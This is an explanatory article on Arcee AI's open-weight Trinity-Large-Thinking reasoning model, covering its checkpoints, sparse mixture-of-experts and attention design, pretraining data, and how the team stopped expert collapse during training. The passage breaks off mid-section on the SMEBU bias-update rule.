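# Trinity-Large-Thinking: Arcee AI's open 400-billion-parameter reasoning model for agents

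## What Arcee released, and the terms needed to follow it

The San Francisco startup Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-Thinking on 1 April 2026. It is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It is also a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate working before it answers. Arcee built it for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling other software along the way. It handles text only. Anyone could download it free from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Arcee later changed the licence. People without the hardware to run the model could pay to use it through Arcee's own online service or through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models.

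Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, wrote in *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (2026) that the company focused on the agents developers now leave running around the clock. These agents need a model that stays coherent over many turns, uses tools reliably and is cheap enough to run constantly. Given its capital and schedule, Arcee did not expect to build the world's best open coding model overnight. Atkins intended the model for developers and companies that want to inspect a model, train it further and run it on their own machines.

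### The terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Trinity's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. It processes the number 1234567 as three of them, 1, 234 and 567. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce text, a computer uses these numbers and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, which is about 512,000 for Trinity.

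Open weights means that a developer publishes those numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, or change the weights by training on further data (fine-tuning). Some people in the industry use "open source" for releases that also include the training code and data. 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026) draws this distinction in retelling a Wall Street Journal report. People use the terms loosely, and while Arcee calls the Trinity models "open-weight" in its technical report, news stories often call the same files "open source".

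In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and selects the highest-scoring ones. In most layers of Trinity Large, the pretrained model underneath Trinity-Large-Thinking, the router selects four of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The parameters used to process a given token, about 13 billion in this model, are called active parameters. Running the model requires enough memory for all of its parameters, but each token requires computation with only the active ones.

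Sources differ on the model's total number of parameters. Arcee AI's Hugging Face page lists about 398 billion. VentureBeat's story on the release gives both 399 billion and 400 billion, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) also gives 400 billion. These differences are due to rounding, since the layer sizes in the technical report imply a total between 398 and 399 billion. Arcee's announcement in December 2025, when the model was still in training, gave 420 billion, which is too high to be explained by rounding. That figure was probably out of date. After its first attempts at training went wrong, the team replaced three mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, and the same calculation for the earlier design gives almost exactly 420 billion.

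Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for Trinity Large was 17 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably do what someone asks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations or records of tasks. Arcee's examples included whole coding sessions, with the edits, tool calls and test results. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

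A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer or its next action. In Arcee AI's example, a user wants a flight, and the trace is a short plan to work out the date of next Tuesday, search for flights from San Francisco to New York, and keep those under $300. A pair of markers separates the trace from the rest of the output, so other software can store the trace or hide it from the user.

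In that example, the trace is followed by a tool call, a structured request that a program run a function. Here the function is a flight search, and the model has filled in the two airports, the date and the price limit. The model cannot run the search itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next step from the longer text. This cycle is the agent loop, and it ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call. In a second example from Arcee, a customer wants to cancel a subscription. The first call looks up the customer's account number from an email address, the second cancels the subscription under that number, and only then does the model write to the customer. Because the second call depends on the result of the first, one malformed call or misread result can spoil every later step, and real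 agent runs are much longer than two calls. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the two harnesses Arcee recommends by name, run loops of this kind.

### From adapting other companies' models to training its own

Mark McQuade, a former Hugging Face employee, founded Arcee in 2023. At first the company did only post-training, which meant adapting open models to the data and tasks of large organisations. It mainly used Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, and later also Alibaba's Qwen. Its own releases included SuperNova, a 70-billion-parameter model for companies to run inside their private clouds. VentureBeat's *Arcee aims to reboot U.S. open source AI with new Trinity models* counts SuperNova among the compact business models that Arcee was then known for.

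That business depended on other firms continuing to publish good models. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview for the January 2026 launch, McQuade said that Meta had more or less withdrawn, Mistral had largely stopped publishing its models in full, and the best open models increasingly came from Chinese laboratories, whose work many of Arcee's American customers would not use. McQuade also said that the old revenue had not been repeatable or sustainable, and that open weights looked like a field where a startup would not have to compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

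Arcee AI also had a technical reason. According to *The Trinity Manifesto*, its December 2025 announcement, further post-training was producing smaller and smaller gains on some demanding tasks, and the remaining failures seemed to occur because the underlying model lacked certain abilities. The company also wanted to build products that keep learning from their users, which it thought would require control of the whole training process.

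Arcee dates its decision to train a very large model to July 2025, though it had clearly begun pretraining before that. AFM-4.5B, its first model trained from scratch, left preview on 29 July after training on 8 trillion tokens, according to *Announcing the Official Launch of AFM-4.5B* (Atkins, 2025). It was a small model, with 4.5 billion parameters, and did not use a mixture of experts. Arcee later described it as an experiment to find out whether the company could train a model from scratch at all. Going by the interview, Arcee chose to move straight from this model to the very large one, and it drastically cut back its customer work so that the same few researchers could concentrate on training.

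Arcee released two intermediate models in December 2025. It built Trinity Mini, with 26 billion parameters and 3 billion active, to find the difficulties of training a mixture of experts before they became expensive. It started Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters and 1 billion active, because it had spare computing time, and continued because the early results were good. Arcee trained each model on 512 Nvidia processors, Mini for about 45 days and Nano for a little over 30.

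Trinity-Large-Preview followed at the end of January 2026. It was a chat model that answered without reasoning first. Sirovatka and colleagues call it a preliminary release because pretraining had taken most of the time on the computing cluster, leaving little for post-training. Atkins said the team spent the next two months expanding its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to suit a model of that size, and that Trinity-Large-Thinking was the result.

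Thirteen of Arcee's roughly 30 staff worked on the models every day, and they relied on two other companies. Before Trinity, Arcee did its post-training on 64 processors. Trinity Large needed 2,048 newer ones, in a cluster managed by the computing company Prime Intellect. Prime Intellect also supplied the reinforcement-learning software for the Preview, and seven of its people are named as authors on the technical report. DatologyAI, a company that selects and prepares training data, curated all of the pretraining text and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, mostly by having models rewrite existing web pages. Arcee says all the work up to the Preview cost about $20 million.

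### The four checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Arcee published four checkpoints from Trinity Large, which suit quite different users.

Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the earliest checkpoint, taken 10 trillion tokens into pretraining. The team had not yet added any instruction data or begun annealing, the late phase in which the adjustments to the weights get progressively smaller. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the page that accompanies the weights, recommends the checkpoint for research into what large models learn from pretraining and for fine-tuning from a clean start. It warns that the checkpoint has had no training for safety or conversation. The context window is only 8,192 tokens. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* also identifies regulated industries such as finance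 and defence as an audience, because they could audit and adapt the model without inheriting behaviour from another company's chatbot training.

This is partly right, but VentureBeat's description of the checkpoint as "raw" is too strong. DatologyAI rewrote some web pages as question-and-answer pairs, so a researcher who finds TrueBase surprisingly good at answering questions could not attribute that to ordinary web text alone. An auditor would also be examining a model trained partly on text generated by other models.

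Trinity-Large-Base is the model at the end of pretraining, after all 17 trillion tokens, the annealing and the extension of the context window. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Base* describes it as a foundation for research and fine-tuning too, and it is probably a better choice than TrueBase for most teams that plan their own post-training. Atkins told Interconnects that models respond far better to reinforcement learning when the last part of pretraining has prepared them for it, and TrueBase stops before that part. However, Trinity-Large-Base is a less clean starting point, because the text Arcee used to extend the context window included some instruction-style data.

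The Preview is for people who want a direct reply without a reasoning trace. Its post-training was light, with 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning by Arcee AI's account. By April it had enough users that Arcee kept it available free on OpenRouter, on less hardware, after its successor came out. Trinity-Large-Thinking also starts from Base, but is meant for agents. A developer who only needs short chat answers gains less from it, because the reasoning trace takes time to write and fills up the context window.

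### Two claims

Arcee made two claims for the new model on the day of release. One was that it came close to Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from Anthropic, at agent work, for roughly 96% less money. The evidence was that it ranked second, just behind Opus 4.6, on PinchBench, a benchmark from the company Kilo made up of tasks for agents like OpenClaw. Arcee charged $0.90 per million output tokens and Anthropic charged $25, a saving of 96.4% per token. That saving applies to a finished job only if the two models need similar numbers of tokens to do it. A high rank on one benchmark also does not establish that the models are close at agent work in general.

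Atkins also claimed that "on many axes" this was "the strongest open model ever released outside of China", but he did not list the axes. Arcee's own table of scores does little to support the claim, because it compares the model only with Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open models, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5. The obvious rivals from outside China were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Google's Gemma 4, which came out in the same week.

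## Designing a 400-billion-parameter model that computes with 13 billion

Arcee can sell the model's output cheaply partly because the network is sparse, meaning that only about a thirtieth of its parameters are used to process any one token. All four Trinity Large checkpoints share this design. According to *Trinity Large*, Arcee's post accompanying the January release, the company could afford just over 30 days on its 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors. It chose such a sparse network so that it could train on enough text in that time.

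Like nearly all current language models, Trinity Large is a transformer, a stack of layers that each modify the vector (list of numbers) representing each token. It has 60 layers, and each vector has 3,072 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector. In the first six layers, the feed-forward part is a single "dense" network that every token uses in full. In the other 54, it is a mixture of experts.

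### How the router picks four experts

Each of those 54 layers has its own router, 256 routed experts and one shared expert that every token uses, so the model selects experts 54 times for each token. Sirovatka and colleagues took this arrangement from DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, so that the routed experts can specialise.

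The router begins by scoring every routed expert:

$$s_i = \sigma(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{e}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the token's vector as it enters the feed-forward part, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a vector of the same length that the model has learned for expert $i$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it tends to be large when they point in similar directions. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1.

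The router then selects the four experts with the highest values of $s_i + b_i$. The bias $b_i$ is a number that the training software raises for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers for experts that receive too many. Next, the router calculates how much each selected expert should count:

$$g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{selected}} s_j}$$

Writing $F_i(\mathbf{u})$ for the output of expert $i$, the vector that leaves the layer is

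$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{u} + F_{\text{shared}}(\mathbf{u}) + \sum_{i \in \text{selected}} g_i \, F_i(\mathbf{u})$$

The bias affects which experts the router selects but does not appear in the weights $g_i$. In a smaller example, the router picks two experts out of three. Their scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58, and their biases are 0, −0.03 and 0.03. The sums are 0.80, 0.57 and 0.61, so the router picks the first and third experts. The third expert's weight is its original score divided by the sum of the two selected experts' original scores, 0.58 / 1.38, or about 0.42. The software can therefore send tokens to different experts without also changing how strongly an expert's output counts.

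Many earlier designs used a softmax function, which makes all the experts' scores add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. A sigmoid computes each score independently. Sirovatka and colleagues preferred the sigmoid because it keeps the function's inputs more stable. Their formulas seem to omit the "route scale" of 2.448 listed in their table of settings. Presumably it multiplies the weights, as a similar constant does in DeepSeek's models. Without this scaling, the four routed experts would together contribute only a weighted average of their outputs, while the shared expert adds its output in full.

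### Where the parameters are

Each expert is a small network of three matrices. Two of them each transform the incoming vector. The network passes one of the results through a smooth curve, then multiplies it by the other, number by number. The third matrix converts the product into the expert's output. The expert size, which is the length of the vectors inside the expert, is 3,072, the same as the width of the model. Each matrix therefore has 3,072 × 3,072 parameters, about 9.4 million, and each expert has 28.3 million. The 13,824 routed experts across the 54 layers have 391.4 billion parameters in total.

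Everything else is small by comparison. Attention uses 48 parallel units, called heads, with 128 numbers each, or 6,144 in total. This takes three matrices of 3,072 × 6,144 and two of 3,072 × 1,024, about 63 million parameters per layer. Similar arithmetic gives the other rows below.

| Part of the network | Parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 391.4 | 6.1 |
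| Shared experts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Six dense feed-forward networks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Routers | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 398.6 | 12.8 |

The second column counts only the output vocabulary table, because the model looks up a single row of the input table for each token. Counting both tables in full gives 13.4 billion, which still rounds to 13 billion. The technical report is inconsistent about the size of a head. Its text defines it as the model width divided by the number of heads, which would be 64, but the report's table lists 128. With 64, the model would have only about 11 billion active parameters, so 128 is almost certainly correct.

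Each dense layer has an internal size of 12,288, making it as large as four experts combined. An expert layer runs four routed experts plus the shared one, so a dense layer takes slightly less computation. Arcee doubled the number of dense layers from three to six to steady training. Each replacement removed about 7.2 billion parameters, which reduced the model's capacity without slowing it down.

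### Why 1.56% and 3% are both correct

Arcee often describes the model's sparsity as 4 of 256, or 1.56%, which is the share of a layer's routed experts that process a given token. The routed experts hold 391 billion parameters in total, and 1.56% of that is the 6.1 billion in the table. Each token also uses the attention matrices, the shared experts and the other parts that are always active, which roughly doubles the figure to 13 billion, or a little over 3% of 400 billion. VentureBeat wrote in January, and again in April, that 1.56% of the parameters, "13B", are active at any time, but 1.56% of 400 billion is 6.25 billion.

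The sparsity is in the feed-forward layers, and attention uses all of its parameters for every token. Both articles also mistakenly say the sparsity is in the attention mechanism.

The distinction affects how Trinity compares with other models. In the table below, the routing figures come from Arcee AI, and the active shares come from *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, a running list of open models by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

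| Model | Routed experts per token | Share of routed experts | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 4 of 256 | 1.56% | 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.78% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8 of 256 | 3.13% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.13% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 8 of 160 | 5.0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 9.4% |

Arcee AI says Trinity is sparser than its peers, with the one exception of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Measured by the share of all parameters that are active, though, Trinity is sparser than Maverick too. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, quotes Meta's explanation that Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers and also sends each token to a shared expert, so more of the network is always in use. In early December 2026, Trinity had the ninth-lowest active share of the 94 models on Raschka's list. Among models released no later than the Preview,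 only Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a slightly lower share, at 3.2%.

The argument for so much sparsity is that how much a model can store depends largely on its total parameters, not just the active ones. The best evidence that this worked for Trinity is a comparison with GLM-4.5, a Chinese model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Sirovatka and colleagues found that the two pretrained models got competitive scores, although Trinity has only about 40% as many active parameters. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, calls their performance practically identical. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the two companies trained on different data and GLM-4.5 was six months older. Sparsity also makes the router harder to keep stable during training.

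### Fewer, larger experts

Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, the smaller models Arcee trained first, have 128 routed experts in each expert layer and use eight per token. Trinity Large has 256 per layer but uses only four per token. An expert's internal size is a quarter of the model width in Nano, half in Mini and equal to it in Large.

The usual argument for small experts is that they let the router tailor the combination of experts more closely to each token. A router in Mini can choose among about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight experts, but a router in Large has only about 175 million different sets of four. Arcee could have halved the size of every expert in Large and used 8 of 512. That would have raised the number of possible sets to around 10^17 and left total and active parameters practically unchanged, though a model may never need nearly that many sets.

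Sirovatka and colleagues say they chose larger experts for throughput, the number of tokens a system can process per second. They don't explain why larger experts help, but there are probably two reasons. The experts are spread over several processors, so sending a token to four experts instead of eight means moving its vector around less. Processors also tend to handle one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than two half-sized ones. Raschka agrees that larger experts help throughput, and points out that the French company Mistral also used them when it adapted the DeepSeek-V3 design for its own large model. It is unclear how much quality Arcee gave up, because Sirovatka and colleagues give no results for a version of Trinity Large with smaller experts.

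### Attention over long inputs

An agent's conversation gets longer with every file it opens and every tool result it receives, so the cost of attention matters a lot for the work Arcee had in mind. In each attention head, the model calculates three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and uses the matches to take a weighted average of their values:

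$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{s \in S_t} \alpha_{t,s} \mathbf{v}_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s \in S_t}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_s}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

In this formula $\mathbf{q}_t$ is the query of the token at position $t$, $\mathbf{k}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_s$ are the key and value at position $s$, and $\mathbf{o}_t$ is the head's output. The softmax turns the matches into weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ that add up to 1. Trinity departs from the standard design in $S_t$, the set of positions that the token can draw on.

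Trinity's layers come in groups of four, each with three local layers followed by a global one, for a total of 45 local and 15 global layers. $S_t$ covers only the latest 4,096 tokens in a local layer and the whole input so far in a global one. Information from 200,000 tokens back can therefore reach a local layer only through an earlier global layer. But at the end of a 262,144-token input, a local layer makes only 1/64 as many comparisons as a global one. Raschka notes that Google's Gemma 3 and Xiaomi's models use five local layers for each global one, and that Trinity's three-to-one ratio and fairly large window resemble those of Olmo 3.

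The two kinds of layer also treat word order differently. Local layers use rotary position embedding, a standard technique that rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that comparing them reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Global layers have no position encoding. A likely advantage is that the model never has to handle a distance that didn't occur in training, because distances within a local layer stay below 4,096 and the global layers don't measure distance.

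Some evidence for this comes from a test that hides several similar facts in a long text and asks for one of them. Sirovatka and colleagues trained the model on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, and at that length it scored 0.994 out of 1. It scored 0.976 at 512,000 tokens, longer than any input it was trained on, but only 0.42 at a million. They credit the combination of the layer pattern and the gating described below, but did not test the two separately. Looking up a hidden fact is also much easier than keeping track of a long coding session, so the scores are limited evidence of how well the model works as an agent.

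### Memory for keys and values

Keys and values don't change once the model has calculated them, so the software that runs the model stores them for later tokens. Trinity reduces this store in two ways. First, it divides its 48 query heads into eight groups of six, and each group shares one set of keys and values. Sirovatka and colleagues say this roughly matches the quality of giving every head its own set. In each layer, a token then needs 8 × 128 numbers for keys and as many for values, which take up 4,096 bytes at 16 bits per number.

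The second saving comes from the local layers, which need to keep only their latest 4,096 tokens. The vLLM project's setup guide for the model lists a context of 262,144 tokens. At that length, the 15 global layers store 16.1 GB and the 45 local layers store less than 0.8 GB, about 17 GB in total. If all 60 layers were global, the total would be about 64 GB, and without the grouping too, it would be 387 GB. These figures are for a single conversation, so ten agents at full length would need about 170 GB with Trinity's design and 644 GB if every layer were global.

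The local layers save much less memory on short inputs. At 8,192 tokens they cut the store from 2.0 GB to about 1.3 GB, and below 4,096 tokens they save nothing. The calculation assumes that the software discards keys and values once they leave the window. Arcee could have saved more with Gemma's five-to-one pattern, which would need under 12 GB at full length, but fewer layers would have had direct access to the whole input.

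### Gates and normalisation

After each attention step, Trinity multiplies every number in the result by a gate between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token's vector. The softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The weight then often goes to an uninformative token, such as the first one, called an attention sink. Gates near 0 remove most of that head's result.

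Sirovatka and colleagues took the gates from Qiu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the gates reduced attention sinks and improved performance on long inputs. They also seem to make sudden jumps in the training error less common, which mattered to a company that could not afford many restarts. The gates add about 19 million parameters per layer, or 1.1 billion in total, which is nearly a tenth of the parameters active for a token.

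Arcee made some other choices only to keep training stable. It rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, because Muon, the training algorithm it used, is more prone than the usual one to let the resulting scores grow out of control. It also normalises the inputs and outputs of both parts of each layer. The scale of the outputs starts at 1/√60, or about 0.13, so each layer at first makes only small changes to a token's vector. According to Raschka, these changes grow as training adjusts the scale.

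By December 2026, other developers were also combining gated attention with three local layers for each global one. Raschka lists Laguna S 2.1, Marin Mochi and Muse Spark Open among their models. Arcee built its version from published work, so these developers may well have arrived at the same combination without copying Trinity.

### Is it two to three times faster?

Arcee AI wrote in January that its design let the model train and run "roughly 2-3x faster for the same hardware" than peers of similar size. Running faster also shortens reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate all of its own attempts.

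Sirovatka and colleagues tested running speed on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. They used vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and stored the weights of every model as 8-bit numbers. They give the speeds only in a chart, and accounts of Arcee's chart differ. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* lists the models compared with Trinity as DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.5. Aigazine lists DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, and describes a lead for Trinity that widens as inputs and outputs get longer. The two may describe different versions of the chart. A widening lead is what one would expect from the local attention layers.

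The claimed speed is plausible against some of these models. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, 2.8 times as many as Trinity, and both GLM models have 32 billion, 2.5 times as many. If speed depended only on active parameters, Trinity would be two to three times faster than these three models, but only about 30% faster than Maverick, which has 17 billion.

Speed also depends on how many requests the server handles at once, which Sirovatka and colleagues do not state for their test. With a single request, the processors read four routed experts per layer from memory for each new token. With many requests, different tokens need different experts, so the processors must read more of them. If the choices were random and even, 64 tokens processed together would use about 63% of the experts in a layer, and 256 tokens would use about 98%. At these loads, the computation per token stays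 low, but most of the saving in memory reads disappears. A buyer would need test results for their own number of users and typical input length.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. In English the difference is small, with an average of 4.84 bytes per token for Trinity and 4.70 for DeepSeek. But Trinity needs about 17% more tokens than DeepSeek for the same text in Korean and about 12% more in Chinese, because Arcee built the vocabulary before its multilingual data was ready. Arcee also tried a vocabulary that includes whole phrases. It shortened reasoning traces by about 27% but didn't improve the model's results in small experiments, so Arcee dropped it. That may have been a mistake, because the model later came to write long reasoning traces, and shortening them would have been useful even without better answers.

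In April, VentureBeat repeated the claim of a two- to threefold speed advantage for Trinity-Large-Thinking. The January result should carry over to the new model, because Arcee AI's Hugging Face page confirms that it has the same architecture as the Preview, but the competing models had changed. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in Arcee's own April comparison, has 10 billion active parameters, fewer than Trinity. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has almost exactly as many total parameters as Trinity, with 17 billion active, and replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with a mechanism that requires less computation. The January test gives no reason to expect Trinity to be twice as fast as either.

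## Pretraining the model and stopping its experts from collapsing

Trinity Large has 13,824 routed experts, and each one is useful only if the router sends it enough text to learn from. In Arcee's first training runs, the load on the experts became increasingly uneven, some experts dropped out of use, and the model stopped improving. Arcee fixed this by changing six things at once, and nobody has established which of them mattered.

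### The text

DatologyAI prepared 20 trillion tokens of text for the model, in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion. Arcee trained on 17 trillion of them, sampled in the same proportions, so the phases came to about 11.05, 3.4 and 2.55 trillion tokens. Each new phase had less general web text and more code, mathematics and science, and DatologyAI also chose better material within each category. Developers commonly save their best text for the end of pretraining, when it seems to improve the finished model more. The TrueBase checkpoint was taken at 10 trillion tokens, about a trillion before the first phase ended, so its training included none of the later mixes.

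Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini had trained on an older mix of 10 trillion tokens, the AFM-4.5B data with much more mathematics and code. The new mix also targeted 14 languages besides English, including Spanish, Mandarin and Bengali. Sirovatka and colleagues do not say how much of it was code, science or any one language. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does give such shares for Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters that the company Reflection released in November 2026. Beam's mix was 40% web text, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics.

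DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens: about 6.5 trillion by rewriting web pages, 1 trillion by similar work in other languages, and 0.8 trillion by rewriting code. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* counts more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens as synthetic, but those 8 trillion seem to belong to the full mix of 20 trillion from which the training tokens were sampled. If synthetic and ordinary text were sampled at the same rate, the model was trained on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of the total.

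For rephrasing, DatologyAI selected high-quality web documents and had language models rewrite them as questions and answers, in the style of a teacher, or with the same information in fewer words. A rambling blog post about why bread fails to rise might become both a short textbook passage and a list of questions and answers, so that training covers the same facts in different words. According to VentureBeat, the aim was to condense the information and help the model reason about it instead of memorising exact strings of tokens.

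The alternative is to repeat good text. Reflection had 13.7 trillion different tokens for Beam and trained it on 23.8 trillion, using the code 2.3 times on average. Rewriting avoids exact repetition, but it takes a lot of computing and can introduce mistakes. Sirovatka and colleagues cite Trinity's final scores as evidence that DatologyAI's combination of selection and rewriting worked. They report no comparison with a model trained on the original pages, so how much the rewriting contributed is unknown.

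### 33 days on 2,048 processors

A standard estimate of the computation in pretraining is six operations per active parameter per token. Running the model forward takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Trinity Large this gives

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{24}$$

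operations. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, so it is slightly low. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for the same text. At the speed Arcee achieved, that would take nearly three years.

Atkins told VentureBeat that pretraining took 33 days and would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of processors. The estimate works out to about 230 trillion operations per second for each of the 2,048 B300s. Reflection trained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 GB300s, which belong to the same generation, and the same calculation gives at least 225 trillion per processor. Both figures are rough, but Arcee seems to have used its processors about as efficiently as Reflection did later with three times as many.

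The B300 was so new that the data centre had to take the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Processors also failed intermittently, though less often after firmware updates. The team kept spare machines ready. A training step normally took about 20 seconds, and the team set an alarm to go off if none finished within three minutes. Each step processed about 101 million tokens for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 134 million after that. Training took around 139,000 steps in total.

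Arcee also took a risk by training with Muon instead of the usual algorithm, AdamW. AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter according to that parameter's recent history, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time. Any proposed change to a matrix, $\mathbf{M}$, can be split into directions with different strengths, written $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ holds the strengths. Muon keeps the directions but makes all the strengths equal, so directions that would have contributed very little count as much as the dominant ones. The change it applies is $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$, scaled by the learning rate.

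Sirovatka and colleagues chose Muon because it helps the model learn more from each token and still works well with very large batches, which suits a cluster of this size. They kept AdamW for the vocabulary tables. Atkins told Interconnects that the team took confidence from Moonshot's use of Muon to train Kimi, although nobody had compared the two algorithms on a model that large. The team then used Nano and Mini as trials.

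### How the experts collapsed

According to Atkins, the first ten days on the cluster went badly. Each run started well, with graphs like those of Nano and Mini, but went wrong after around a trillion tokens.

The clearest sign was a measure called MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i n_i - \bar{n}}{\bar{n}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$ in a training step, and $\bar{n}$ is the average over all the experts in the layer. MaxVio is 0 when every expert has the same load and 1 when the busiest expert has twice the average load. In Trinity Large, where the router picks four of 256 experts for each token, MaxVio can reach 63 if one expert processes every token. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then suddenly climbed. The loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, stopped falling,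 and the test scores levelled off too.

*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) describes the feedback loop that makes collapse a constant danger. An expert that happens to get slightly more tokens early on also gets more training. It becomes better suited to those tokens, so the router sends it still more of them, while neglected experts learn little and fall further behind. The model then has much less usable capacity than its parameter count suggests. Uneven loads also slow training. Arcee spread each layer's 256 experts over eight processors, 32 on each, and the others must wait for the processor with the busiest expert. NVIDIA credits the fast links between its processors with making such a division efficient, but they cannot make up for uneven loads.

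The team first tried three targeted changes. It lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It stopped applying weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero, to the normalisation parameters. It also raised a small constant in the normalisation formula that guards against dividing by numbers close to zero. Each change helped for a while, but then MaxVio rose sharply again.

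At the average speed of the final run, getting to a trillion tokens takes about two days, so ten days left time for only about five attempts. (It is unclear whether the 33 days include those ten. If they do, the final run was considerably faster than the estimate above suggests.) Short of time, the team made six changes together:

1. It replaced the rule for adjusting the experts' biases with a new one, SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly on very small models.
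2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers in the main matrix multiplications, giving up some speed for precision.
3. It added z-loss, a penalty that discourages the model's raw output scores from growing very large.
4. It added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, for using the experts unevenly within a single sequence.
5. It increased the number of dense layers at the start of the network from three to six.
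6. It masked attention between documents, so that a token could no longer draw on an unrelated document packed into the same sequence.

MaxVio stopped rising, the experts stayed balanced for the rest of the run, and the loss kept falling smoothly. Arcee and NVIDIA both advertise that training had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can ruin a large run. That is true of the final run, but earlier runs failed even without loss spikes.

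One of the six changes, z-loss, could not have helped end the collapse, because a bug in the training code had set its weight to zero. The team noticed later, when the largest output scores kept growing, and introduced the penalty in the middle of training. It had planned a weight of 0.0001 but used a hundredth of that because larger values destabilised the network. The smaller weight stopped the growth, but the experts had already been balanced for some time by then.

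### The new balancing rule

The balancing rule adjusts the experts' biases after every training step. Nano and Mini used a rule from Wang and colleagues (2024), *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, which DeepSeek made popular:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma \, \operatorname{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

The sign function is +1 for an expert with fewer tokens than average and −1 for an expert with more, so every bias moves by the same amount, $\gamma$. An expert 1% over its share has its bias lowered by as much as an expert with ten times its share. Near balance, the biases therefore keep overshooting and never settle. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this jitter caused the instability. They also argued that it gets worse with more experts, since the combined size of a layer's bias changes grows with the square root of their number. With 256 experts, it is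 about 1.4 times as large as with the 128 in Nano and Mini.

SMEBU stands for soft-clamped momentum expert bias updates. It first expresses each expert's shortfall or excess as a fraction of the average load, then converts that into a correction:

$$v_i = \frac{\bar{n} - n_i}{\bar{n}}, \qquad \Delta b_i = \lambda \tanh(\kappa v_i)$$

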